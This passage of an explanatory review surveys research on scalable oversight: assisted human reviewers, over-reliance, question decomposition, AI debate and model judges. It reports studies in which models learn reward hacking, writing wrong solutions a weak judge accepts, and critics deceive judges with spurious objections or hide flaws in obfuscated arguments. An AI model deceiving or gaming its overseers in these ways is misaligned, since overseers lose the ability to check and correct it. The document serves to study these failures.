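| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of participants with assistant | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants using the assistant did better than either they or the assistant did alone. Individually, they closed a little over half the gap to the experts on MMLU and about 63% of it on QuALITY. They did this partly by testing the assistant in ways that required little knowledge of the subject. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and looked them up in the story. On MMLU, some asked about each answer option separately, clearing the conversation each time, to check whether the replies were consistent. Several asked for individual facts before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer would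 not influence them.

The experiment was small, and its design favoured the method. Each task had five participants, and Bowman and colleagues removed the best one from each because that person, working alone, outperformed the assistant. The design requires an assistant that is better at the task than the unaided participants, but this step also removed the people it was least likely to help. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which helped them learn which strategies worked. Real overseers of very capable systems would not have those answers. They would also need to know when to doubt themselves, which assisted participants did poorly on MMLU. Their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 questions, but it was right on only 81% of them.

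### Sending each case to a person or to the AI

By 2025, AI systems could do some checking tasks better than the people they were meant to assist. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied one such task at Google DeepMind. The task was to decide whether a sentence from an answer by Google's Gemini model was factually accurate. The researchers used verdicts from high-quality human raters on 1,918 such sentences as ground truth. The other participants were online workers screened for general competence but not for skill at checking facts.

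Their AI system splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. It does this 50 times for each sentence. The most common verdict becomes its answer, and the share of valid attempts that agree with it becomes its confidence. If 31 of 50 valid attempts give the verdict "accurate", the answer is "accurate" with a confidence of 0.62.

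The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and individual workers on 75.1%. A majority vote of the workers, with 5.5 ratings per sentence on average, reached 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right on only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the workers' vote. Jain and colleagues therefore used the AI's verdicts where it was confident and the workers' verdicts on the rest.

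The calculation is the same as in READY's formula, except that Chatrath and colleagues assumed the accuracy of the human reviewers, and here it came from real people. The 280 sentences are 14.6% of the total, and people were 10.8 percentage points more accurate on them, so sending them to people raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points, to 89.3%.

This was a real gain, about 30 more correct verdicts, but it took a lot of labor. Workers gave around 14 ratings an hour on the harder sentences in later rounds. At that pace, 5.5 ratings for each of 280 sentences would take about 110 hours, or more than three and a half hours per additional correct verdict. The team also chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the result, so the gain on new sentences might be smaller.

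Routing by confidence also means that people never see the errors the AI makes with high confidence. Based on the reported accuracies, the AI made about 236 mistakes, about 111 on low-confidence sentences and 125 on the others. Those 125 would remain even if people correctly judged every sentence they received, so total accuracy could not exceed about 93.5%. Sending more cases to these workers would not have helped, because the AI was more accurate than they were on high-confidence sentences.

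### Evidence alone or a full report

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the cases it had passed to them. The AI did worse than people on those sentences, so its advice could easily do harm. The researchers divided workers into ten groups of about 72. One group had no assistance. The others saw different parts of the AI's output, such as search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdicts and stated confidence. One of these groups saw two AI reports supporting opposite verdicts.

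Showing workers the search results and quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of assistance that significantly improved their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences. These workers were right 73.3% of the time. When the cases are divided as Bridgers describes, the improvement came mainly from those where the AI's own verdict was right, in which the quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where the AI's verdict was wrong, workers with the quotations were right 64.0% of the time, about the same as the 61.5% accuracy of workers without assistance.

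Workers who also saw the reasoning and the verdict did better still when the AI was right, reaching 86%. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than people working alone, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Adding a confidence figure did not prevent this, even though the figures were fairly accurate and workers saw an on-screen warning that the AI could be mistaken. The two opposing reports neither misled people nor helped them.

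To combine the two methods, the researchers collected more ratings from workers who had the quotations and again took a majority vote.

| Method | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Individual workers alone | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of workers | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| Low-confidence cases to unassisted workers | 89.3% |
| Low-confidence cases to workers with quotations | 91.3% |

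Some of the last two points probably came from practice, because the researchers had opened the final round to everyone who had taken part before. In a later experiment with practised workers, individual accuracy without assistance rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and quotations no longer made a significant difference. The fullest report, which gave reasoning, a verdict and a confidence level, now lowered accuracy. Routing still helped, bringing accuracy to 90.3%.

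Assistance that suits beginners may be useless or harmful a few months later, so an organisation would have to keep testing it as its reviewers improve. The AI will improve too, and Jain and colleagues expect that it will become harder to collect expert verdicts good enough to show whether assistance works. Sandwiching experiments would then lose the expert judgments they use to check the assisted reviewers.

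### When adding a person makes the result worse

The DeepMind team had to look for the part of the task where people could still contribute. In many experiments, a person paired with an AI system produced worse results than the better of the two achieved alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

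The differences are expressed as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples, so that results from tasks with different scales can be compared. The human-AI pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

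The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the pair outperformed both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone, with a g of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three classification tasks from a single study, all with the same design. In one, spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In another, identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice. They suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment over the AI's.

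The average effect also depended on the kind of task. It was negative when pairs chose among fixed options (g = −0.27) and positive when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), though the positive result could have been due to chance. Much of oversight consists of choosing among fixed options, such as whether to approve a change, so the negative figure is more relevant. Explanations and confidence figures, which many designers of assistants had relied on, made no significant difference.

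Those experiments mostly predate modern chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a similar analysis of experiments with generative AI, based on 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier ones. Pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, pairs again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the experiments were not designed to show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

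This second analysis is itself work that people could not check in full. AI agents found the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage and had an agent built on a different family of models check others. They call their own checks a sanity check and acknowledge that different models may make similar errors. The analysis agrees with the earlier one, which did not use this automated process, so the pattern is more credible than if it rested on the second analysis alone.

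As AI systems get better at judging, adding a person will lower measured accuracy in more of oversight. This is a serious problem for the hope that assistants will let people keep up, but it is not a reason to remove people from every decision. Finding out which of two judges is better requires ground truth. Average accuracy on ordinary cases is also a poor guide to cases where the AI might miss the same errors as the system it is checking, or where a rare mistake would do great harm. If an organisation cannot yet trust an AI with the final decision, the alternative to an assisted person is a person working alone, and people did better with assistance than without it in both analyses.

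Bowman and colleagues also found a gain where the average result predicts a loss. Their assistant did better than the participants, but the pair did better than either alone. Their participants could question the assistant at length and learned from the correct answers. Most people in the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues collected only received the AI's advice and then decided.

### How people stop checking

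Over-reliance can grow with use. Spatola (2026) summarises his own experiments in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. Assistants that gave direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time than assistants that supported people's own thinking. When the assistant later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to spot even obvious errors. The article is a commentary without figures, so it does not show how large or lasting the effect was. A short trial might miss this problem, since people may check carefully at first and less once the assistant has often been right.

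Having too much to check makes this worse. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops in which people from psychology and computer science oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they worked out what the AI was good and bad at, or concentrated on borderline grades. The workshops did not measure whether these approaches caught more errors, but people who find checking pointless are unlikely to keep doing it carefully for months.

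Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the design of AI agents makes human oversight even harder. A person using an agent is trying to get a job done and is also supposed to judge whether each step is safe. The agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and keeps interrupting to ask for permission. People get tired of these requests and begin to approve them without looking closely. Because they no longer do the underlying work, they also gradually lose the skill needed to judge it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators become less prepared to take over from a failing machine as the machine does more of the work.

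Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads well, training can favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, a form of reward hacking that exploits reviewers' fatigue and makes careful checking even rarer.

This is a position paper with no new experiment. Its evidence comes from studies of other kinds of automation, research on chatbots and accounts by people who use agents. This evidence gives good reason to worry that people who oversee agents will lose skill, but it doesn't measure that loss. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to read, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen. The difference is real, but it applies less to work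 that a person can review and undo afterwards. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed mostly reviewed finished code, and they took shortcuts because of volume and unfamiliarity more than because of interruptions.

### Remedies

Showing evidence without a verdict has the best experimental support. It does not give the person a conclusion to agree with, and in the DeepMind experiment it did no measurable harm on sentences that the AI had judged wrongly. However, it takes time, because the person has to read the quotations and reach a conclusion. It also depends on which evidence the AI selects. The DeepMind system guaranteed that its quotations came word for word from the web page, but a set of accurate quotations can still leave out the one that matters. The experiment did not test an assistant that selected evidence to mislead, only one that sometimes made mistakes.

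A second remedy is deliberate friction, which makes it harder to approve something without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having people record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation, letting them choose whether to see it at all, or asking them at important moments what assumption their approval rests on. Earlier work that Bowman and colleagues cite gives the first suggestion some support. In that work, people and AI did worse together when the AI answered before the person had tried the problem. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' own study noticed something similar.

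Friction uses up some of the time the assistant was supposed to save. In the earlier example, 100 reviewers faced 20,000 items a week, and an assistant that cut each review to fifteen minutes let them cover 60%. If reviewers then spent five more minutes forming their own view first, coverage would fall to 45%. The extra time would still be worthwhile if the faster reviews were not competent, since those would not count as coverage. Otherwise it makes sense to save friction for decisions that are hard to reverse. Users may also resist it. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people tend to dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

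The third remedy is to plant known errors in the work and see whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues propose treating missed errors as a signal that a reviewer needs a break, a change of task or more training. Planted errors could also measure how accurate human reviewers are at their real workload, the figure that READY's calculation lacked. A useful estimate requires a fair number of planted errors. If a team catches 14 of 20, the best estimate of its detection rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. If it catches 140 of 200, the range narrows to 63% to 76%.

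Planted errors can reveal over-reliance only if the assistant misses or approves some of them. Otherwise a reviewer who repeats the assistant's comments will get a perfect score. The contractors who trained CriticGPT produced roughly this kind of error when they looked for bugs that an existing critic would sometimes miss. Planting such errors takes skilled people's time, and someone has to make sure that none stay in the product. Planted errors can also differ from natural ones. In CriticGPT's test sets, the inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find than the natural bugs, which contractors had already caught once. The detection rate for planted errors is therefore only a rough guide to how many real ones get through. Reviewers who know that missed errors will count against them may also start looking for whatever the planted ones have in common.

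## Splitting hard questions and letting models debate

When an assistant criticises a piece of work, a person still has to judge all of it. Some work is too large for that, so two methods aim to reduce what the person has to judge. Decomposition splits a question into smaller ones until each is easy to answer and check. In debate, two models argue over the answer until they reach a point narrow enough for a person to settle.

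### Checking a report claim by claim

Suppose a 60-page report concludes that a city would save money over twelve years by replacing its diesel buses with electric ones, and an official has to decide whether that is right. She could split the conclusion into three questions: what the diesel buses would cost, what the electric buses would cost, and whether the report compares the two correctly. She could then split the cost of the electric buses into purchase price, electricity, chargers and maintenance, and the cost of electricity into distance travelled, electricity used per kilometre and price per unit. She would eventually reach claims such as "the depot pays 18 cents per kilowatt-hour", which an AI assistant can check against an invoice.

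Say there are 50 such claims. Assistants check each one and attach the evidence, and other assistants combine the answers level by level until they have answered the original question. If a claim takes six minutes to check, the official would need five hours to check all 50 herself, but only one hour to check ten chosen at random. She also has to check how the question was split, because if nobody asked whether the batteries would need replacing after eight years, all 50 answers could be right and the conclusion still wrong.

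Amplification, proposed by Christiano and colleagues in 2018, uses question splitting to train a model. A person splits a hard question into parts, copies of the model answer them, and developers then train the model to produce the combined answer in one step. The improved model answers the parts in the next round, so the person can start from a harder question. The model learns from answers that no person could have worked out alone, but it also learns any mistakes in them.

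### How small errors add up

If the report's conclusion depends on all 50 claims, and the assistants are right about each with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, the chance that they are right about all of them is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

or 61%. To be 95% sure of the whole, the official would need assistants that are right about 99.9% of the time on each claim.

If exactly one of the 50 answers is wrong, spot-checking ten at random will find it only 20% of the time. If five are wrong, the chance of finding at least one is 69%. Spot checks are therefore better for estimating how reliable the assistants usually are than for finding a single error that would ruin this report.

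If the errors are independent, taking a majority vote over three answers to each question raises the chance that all 50 results are right from 61% to 98.5%. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

One mistake can also cause others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the risk of taking more steps from contamination, in which an agent reuses a wrong result, and from cascades, in which one error affects several later steps. In the bus report, a wrong figure for annual distance would distort the costs of diesel, electricity and maintenance. The paper cites a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. At 99% reliability per step, ten independent steps all succeed about 90% of the time. Short runs are therefore a sensible precaution, but each intervention takes human time.

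### A debate, move by move

Random spot checks spend most of the official's hour on claims that are fine. In a debate, a second model has a reason to find the claim that isn't. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a model that writes a large pull request:

1. The first model submits the code and claims that it works.
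2. The second model claims that a particular function returns a wrong value for a certain input.
3. The first model traces the function step by step on that input and defends the value.
4. The second model disputes one step, which calls a software library.
5. The first model cites the library's documentation.
6. The second model replies that the live system runs a different version of the library.
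7. A person looks up the version and decides who is right.

The person never has to read or understand the whole pull request. During training, the winner receives a reward and the loser a matching penalty, so each model gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The method relies on the claim by Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to defend every part of a false account, because an honest opponent can refute it by finding a single flaw.

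### What the theory proves

Irving and colleagues supported their proposal with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They showed that a judge with limited time can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE by watching a debate between two perfect players. PSPACE contains the problems a computer could solve with a manageable amount of memory, even if it took impossibly long. Working out who should win from a given position in a game on a large board can be such a problem. Nobody could examine every line of play, but two perfect players can play out a single line, and the judge only has to see who won.

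The result left open how much of a debate the judge has to inspect. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, found that it can be very little. In the technique they call cross-examination, one debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step in a long calculation. The other, Bob, points to a step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. If each step is a simple logical operation on two inputs, the judge reads at most

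log₂(number of steps) + 3

bits: enough to identify the step Bob chose, plus the value Alice claimed for it and its two inputs. For a calculation of about a million steps, that is 23 bits. They also proved that a number of bits that grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide.

If a similar result held for real work, a shortage of reviewer hours would matter much less. But the theorem assumes that Bob can find any error Alice makes and that the judge checks the disputed step correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as correct by definition. Its own analysis allows for people making mistakes when they carry out a check, and its guarantees depend on how often they do.

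### Arguments that hide their flaw

The assumption that Bob can find any error fails in an important case, the obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater gives a wrong answer to an easy question and supports it with a long chain of difficult claims. The opponent may know that the answer is false, and so that some claim in the chain is wrong, but have no practical way to find which one. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 paper, such arguments arose spontaneously in experiments that Barnes described in 2020.

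A long argument can mislead a judge because small chances of error compound. If an argument has 200 steps and each seems 99.5% likely to be right, the chance that the whole argument is sound is about 37%. Yet a judge who looks at any one step will almost always find it acceptable, and an honest opponent who has to choose a single step to attack will usually choose a sound one and lose.

An earlier solution, doubly-efficient debate, requires debaters to write out a complete argument that a person could judge at every point. For a pull request, they would have to document how and why each piece of code works. The method lets an honest debater win with realistic computing power, but it covers fewer problems, and debaters can no longer skip details that nobody disputes.

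Prover-estimator debate still follows only a short path through the argument, but it changes who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, states how probable he thinks each one is, without attacking any of them. Alice must then pick a probability she disputes and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach something a person can judge. If Alice has hidden a flaw so well that she cannot locate it either, Bob can assign low probabilities to her claims and win, because she cannot show that any of them is unreasonable.

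Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win under this protocol if she can split the problem into claims she can settle and if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the claims don't greatly change the conclusion. They also prove that an honest Bob, using an amount of computation comparable to Alice's, can win on average against a dishonest Alice even when her argument is unstable.

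The stability condition makes the protocol reject some true answers. If an argument depends on 50 independent claims all being true, it is 95% likely to be sound when each claim is 99.9% likely, but only 61% likely when each is 99% likely. People can rarely estimate probabilities precisely enough to tell 99.9% from 99%, so it is reasonable to distrust an argument that depends on the difference. For code, Alice could make her case more stable by supplying many overlapping tests, so that no single test is decisive. There may be correct work for which no one can find a stable argument, and overseers using this protocol would have to reject that work or judge it another way.

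The first version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which left an error in the main theorem. A revision dated July 2026 corrects this. The theorem describes players who have learned to play well. Experiments are still needed to show whether training produces such players and whether real judges decide correctly.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

In most early experiments, the debaters could read a story that the judge could not. This difference in information stands in for a difference in ability, and people who have read the whole story provide the correct answers. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. As *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains, researchers assign the adviser the right answer only half the time, so a judge who always trusts the adviser does no better than chance.

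*Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on FAR.AI's site, describes the 2023 experiment that introduced this comparison. The researchers hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about stories, and judges did significantly better with two debaters than with one adviser. Many of the judges' mistakes with one adviser happened because the adviser obscured relevant evidence that an opponent could have pointed out.

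In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. Two copies of a model argued for different answers to a question about a story, using at most 900 words over three rounds. They could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text. Human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time with no help, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate. AI judges scored 48%, 54% and 76% in the same three conditions. People who had read the text were right about 89% of the time on questions of this difficulty.

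The debate also reduced reading time. At 240 words a minute, a person reads 900 words in about four minutes and a 5,000-word story in about 21. The story is an easier test than real work, though, because somebody could always settle a dispute about it by finding the right passage.

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. AI judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser became more persuasive. This is the best early evidence that when models argue against each other, their persuasive skill can help judges find the truth.

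Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question directly. So some of the benefit in the earlier experiments came from showing the judge passages it could not otherwise see, rather than from better checking.

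### Debates without a hidden text

Two later studies with human judges used no hidden text. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 before and after AI models argued about them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, and neither had the correct answer or any special document. The researchers balanced the participants so that about half began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed.

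| Accuracy of human judges | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, hidden story (unaided → aided) | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (before → after) | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, unfamiliar science (before → after) | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Debate did better than a single adviser in all three, but the gains were smaller without the hidden text. In Carro and colleagues' study, judges chose between two statements, so their score of 57.6% was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Debate corrected many false beliefs but did not make people reliable judges of the subject.

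When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts by vote after a debate, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, though this multiplies the human time per question. Discussion among the judges did not measurably improve accuracy further. In a larger pool of judgments, 61.3% were right overall, but 75% were right when people stated a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. These confident judgments made up only 28% of the pool, so the other 72% would have needed some further check.

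The debating models still knew things that most of these people did not, such as facts about supersonic aircraft, and the debates gave people a way to hear them. AI judges knew more at the start and benefited less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could have been due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed this difference in information more fully. A weaker AI judge saw the task, which was a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a stronger model's proposed solution, and had to say whether the solution was correct. The single adviser defended its own solution, so it didn't have to argue for an answer it thought was wrong. In a debate, a critic could agree or disagree with the solution.

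Debate beat the single adviser in three of five pairings of models, by about 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. The gain came mostly from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have accepted. Debate didn't help in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a correct solution, and the judge did less checking of its own once it had a critic's opinion to read. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but this explanation is plausible, and the judge's reduced checking resembles over-reliance in people. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so one independent critique provided nearly all the benefit with less computation.

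The weakest judges may do better when models collaborate than when they compete. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. The least capable AI judges did 6.3% better on average with this method than with debate, but more capable judges did about 3% worse.

### Training models to debate

Those experiments tested whether a debate helps a judge decide. Irving and colleagues also wanted to use the verdicts as rewards in training. A method that works on a fixed set of debates might fail in training, because the model has many chances to learn what the judge gets wrong.

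In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems with known answers, which they withheld from training. The model being trained wrote solutions, and a weaker model judged them. When the judge saw only the solution, the model being trained soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, receiving more reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts then remained reliable for much longer.

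The highest accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the known answers. The two-point gain is small, but the later stability matters more, because developers working without known answers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

The researchers limited the critics to 150 words or less. In early trials without a limit, the critic's replies grew longer until it won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think that a model will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players, but they concede that a short limit may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle flaw. They also cite a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which debate training raised accuracy but the critic learned to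 deceive the judge with spurious objections.

### Whether persuasive skill favours the truth

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) propose measuring how much better a model scores by telling the truth than by deceiving the judge, which the judge's accuracy does not directly show. If the advantage from honesty is small or negative, more skilled debaters do not help and may do harm.

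*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to worry about relying on a single AI adviser. Its four experiments, run for the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, involved 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position, such as one on a British political issue, before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI system. Elite competitive debaters, who had prepared in advance and could win cash prizes, shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. The AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more. In a separate test, an AI system was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity.

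The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much information they gave. They made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, and listeners were barely more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of its claims were false.

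The study tests how well people handle a fluent adviser without help, and they were poor at spotting false claims. It does not test debate, because nobody argued the other side in these conversations and policy positions have no correct answers to check against. The effect on opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, but this would help little in oversight, where the judge gives a verdict straight away.

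An opponent can challenge false claims, but judges still respond to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in short detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used rhetorical devices meant to exploit human biases, while the evidence stayed much the same. The devices shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only versions that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so ordinary rhetoric may have a weaker effect.

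Khan and colleagues' judges had quotations that a program had checked, which gave honest debaters evidence that a liar could not easily match. The people judging the detective stories had not read them and had to rely on two competing accounts. A shift of 8.6 points would usually not change the verdict in a single debate. Over thousands of training debates, however, a model would earn extra reward for using the style, whether or not it was right, and would learn to use it. A word limit would remove the advantage of length but not that of other stylistic devices.

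## Model judges checked against a few human labels

Critiques and debates usually leave a person to decide each case. Many evaluations instead use a model judge, an AI model that scores or ranks another model's output. A model judge can grade thousands of answers in the time a person needs for a few, but someone has to measure its error against human labels, which are verdicts on individual items by people competent to give them. Labels are expensive, so researchers have tried to work out how few a study needs.

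### How a model judge scores

A model judge is usually a general chat model with written instructions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to use one: picking the better of two answers, grading a single answer on a scale, or grading an answer against a reference solution. Comparing pairs picks up small differences, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Grading answers one at a time takes fewer judgments, but it can miss those differences, and the grades may shift if the judge model changes.

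"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" compared GPT-4's verdicts with people's on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and on Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Developers often cite agreement rates like this to justify replacing human raters.

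### Known biases

Judges tend to favour the answer they see first. Zheng and colleagues showed judges pairs of similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 24%, although some of the answers were so alike that people might have struggled too. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, still found the bias for every criterion and language it covered. On overall quality, judges gave the same verdict in both orders 70% of the time. They chose the answer shown first both times in 16% of comparisons, and the answer shown second both times in 5%. The strength of the bias also depends on the judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could be chance.

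The usual remedy for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. This doubles the number of judge calls and turns many comparisons into ties. Putting the answers in random order requires no extra calls and cancels the bias on average, though individual verdicts remain unreliable.

Judges may also favour long answers. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by adding a reworded copy of a list already in each answer. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. In *PRIMEAPE*, when people called a comparison a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer in 69% of cases. But GPT-4o-mini favoured length by 11 points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured it slightly less. A length correction that helps one judge may therefore make another worse.

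A judge's preference for its own style is harder to measure, because a model that rates its own answers highly may have written better ones. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 25% higher, but Zheng and colleagues had too little data to call this self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical conversations, separates self-preference from answer quality by comparing the rank an answer gets from the model that wrote it with the ranks the same answer gets from other models. Judges can also make the same mistakes as models similar to them.

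Model judges also make errors unrelated to style. Wrong answers to simple maths questions misled GPT-4 into accepting them in 14 of 20 trials, including on a problem it could solve when asked separately. The number fell to six when Zheng and colleagues had it reason step by step, and to three when they gave it a reference solution.

### Judges that run checks first

If an agent claims to have repaired a file, a judge that only reads text cannot tell whether it did. Newer judges look for evidence before giving a verdict, and may run code, open files, search the web, split an answer into claims, or have several models challenge each other's findings. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared five such judges with three that only reason about the text, using three collections of answer pairs with known verdicts.

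| Score (%) | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge, which uses tools while reasoning | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| Four other judges that run checks | 52.0–87.6 | 50.2–66.9 | 44.8–51.9 |
| Three judges that only reason | 80.1–86.0 | 70.4–73.9 | 64.6–67.7 |

Running checks did not reliably help. On JudgeBench, four of the five judges did about as well as guessing. The judges were mostly small models with different training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the checks. The tests also use fixed pairs of written answers, and a judge can often choose between them just by reading. You et al. call for tests where the verdict depends on evidence the judge has to find.

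### How a judge that agrees with people can rank models wrongly

Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and a study uses its answers as the answer key. Model A gets the same 80 right and five more, for a true score of 85. Model B gets the 80 right and 15 more, for a true score of 95. When a model and the judge are both wrong, they gave the same answer, so the model is marked correct. Model A therefore scores 95, including 15 shared mistakes, and Model B scores 85, including five.

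Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this reversal happens on yes-or-no questions whenever every model correctly answers all the questions the judge answers correctly. Real models don't fully meet this condition, but part of the effect remains. Using Llama3-70B's answers as the key for MMLU, a collection of exam questions, badly scrambled the ranking of the ten best models, even though 79% of those answers were right.

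If a judge's scores match the true scores on a share r of the items, its average can still be off by as much as 1 − r in either direction. Without further assumptions, a study can safely rank two models only if they differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 30 percentage points at 85% agreement. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so ranking them would require agreement of around 99% for every model.

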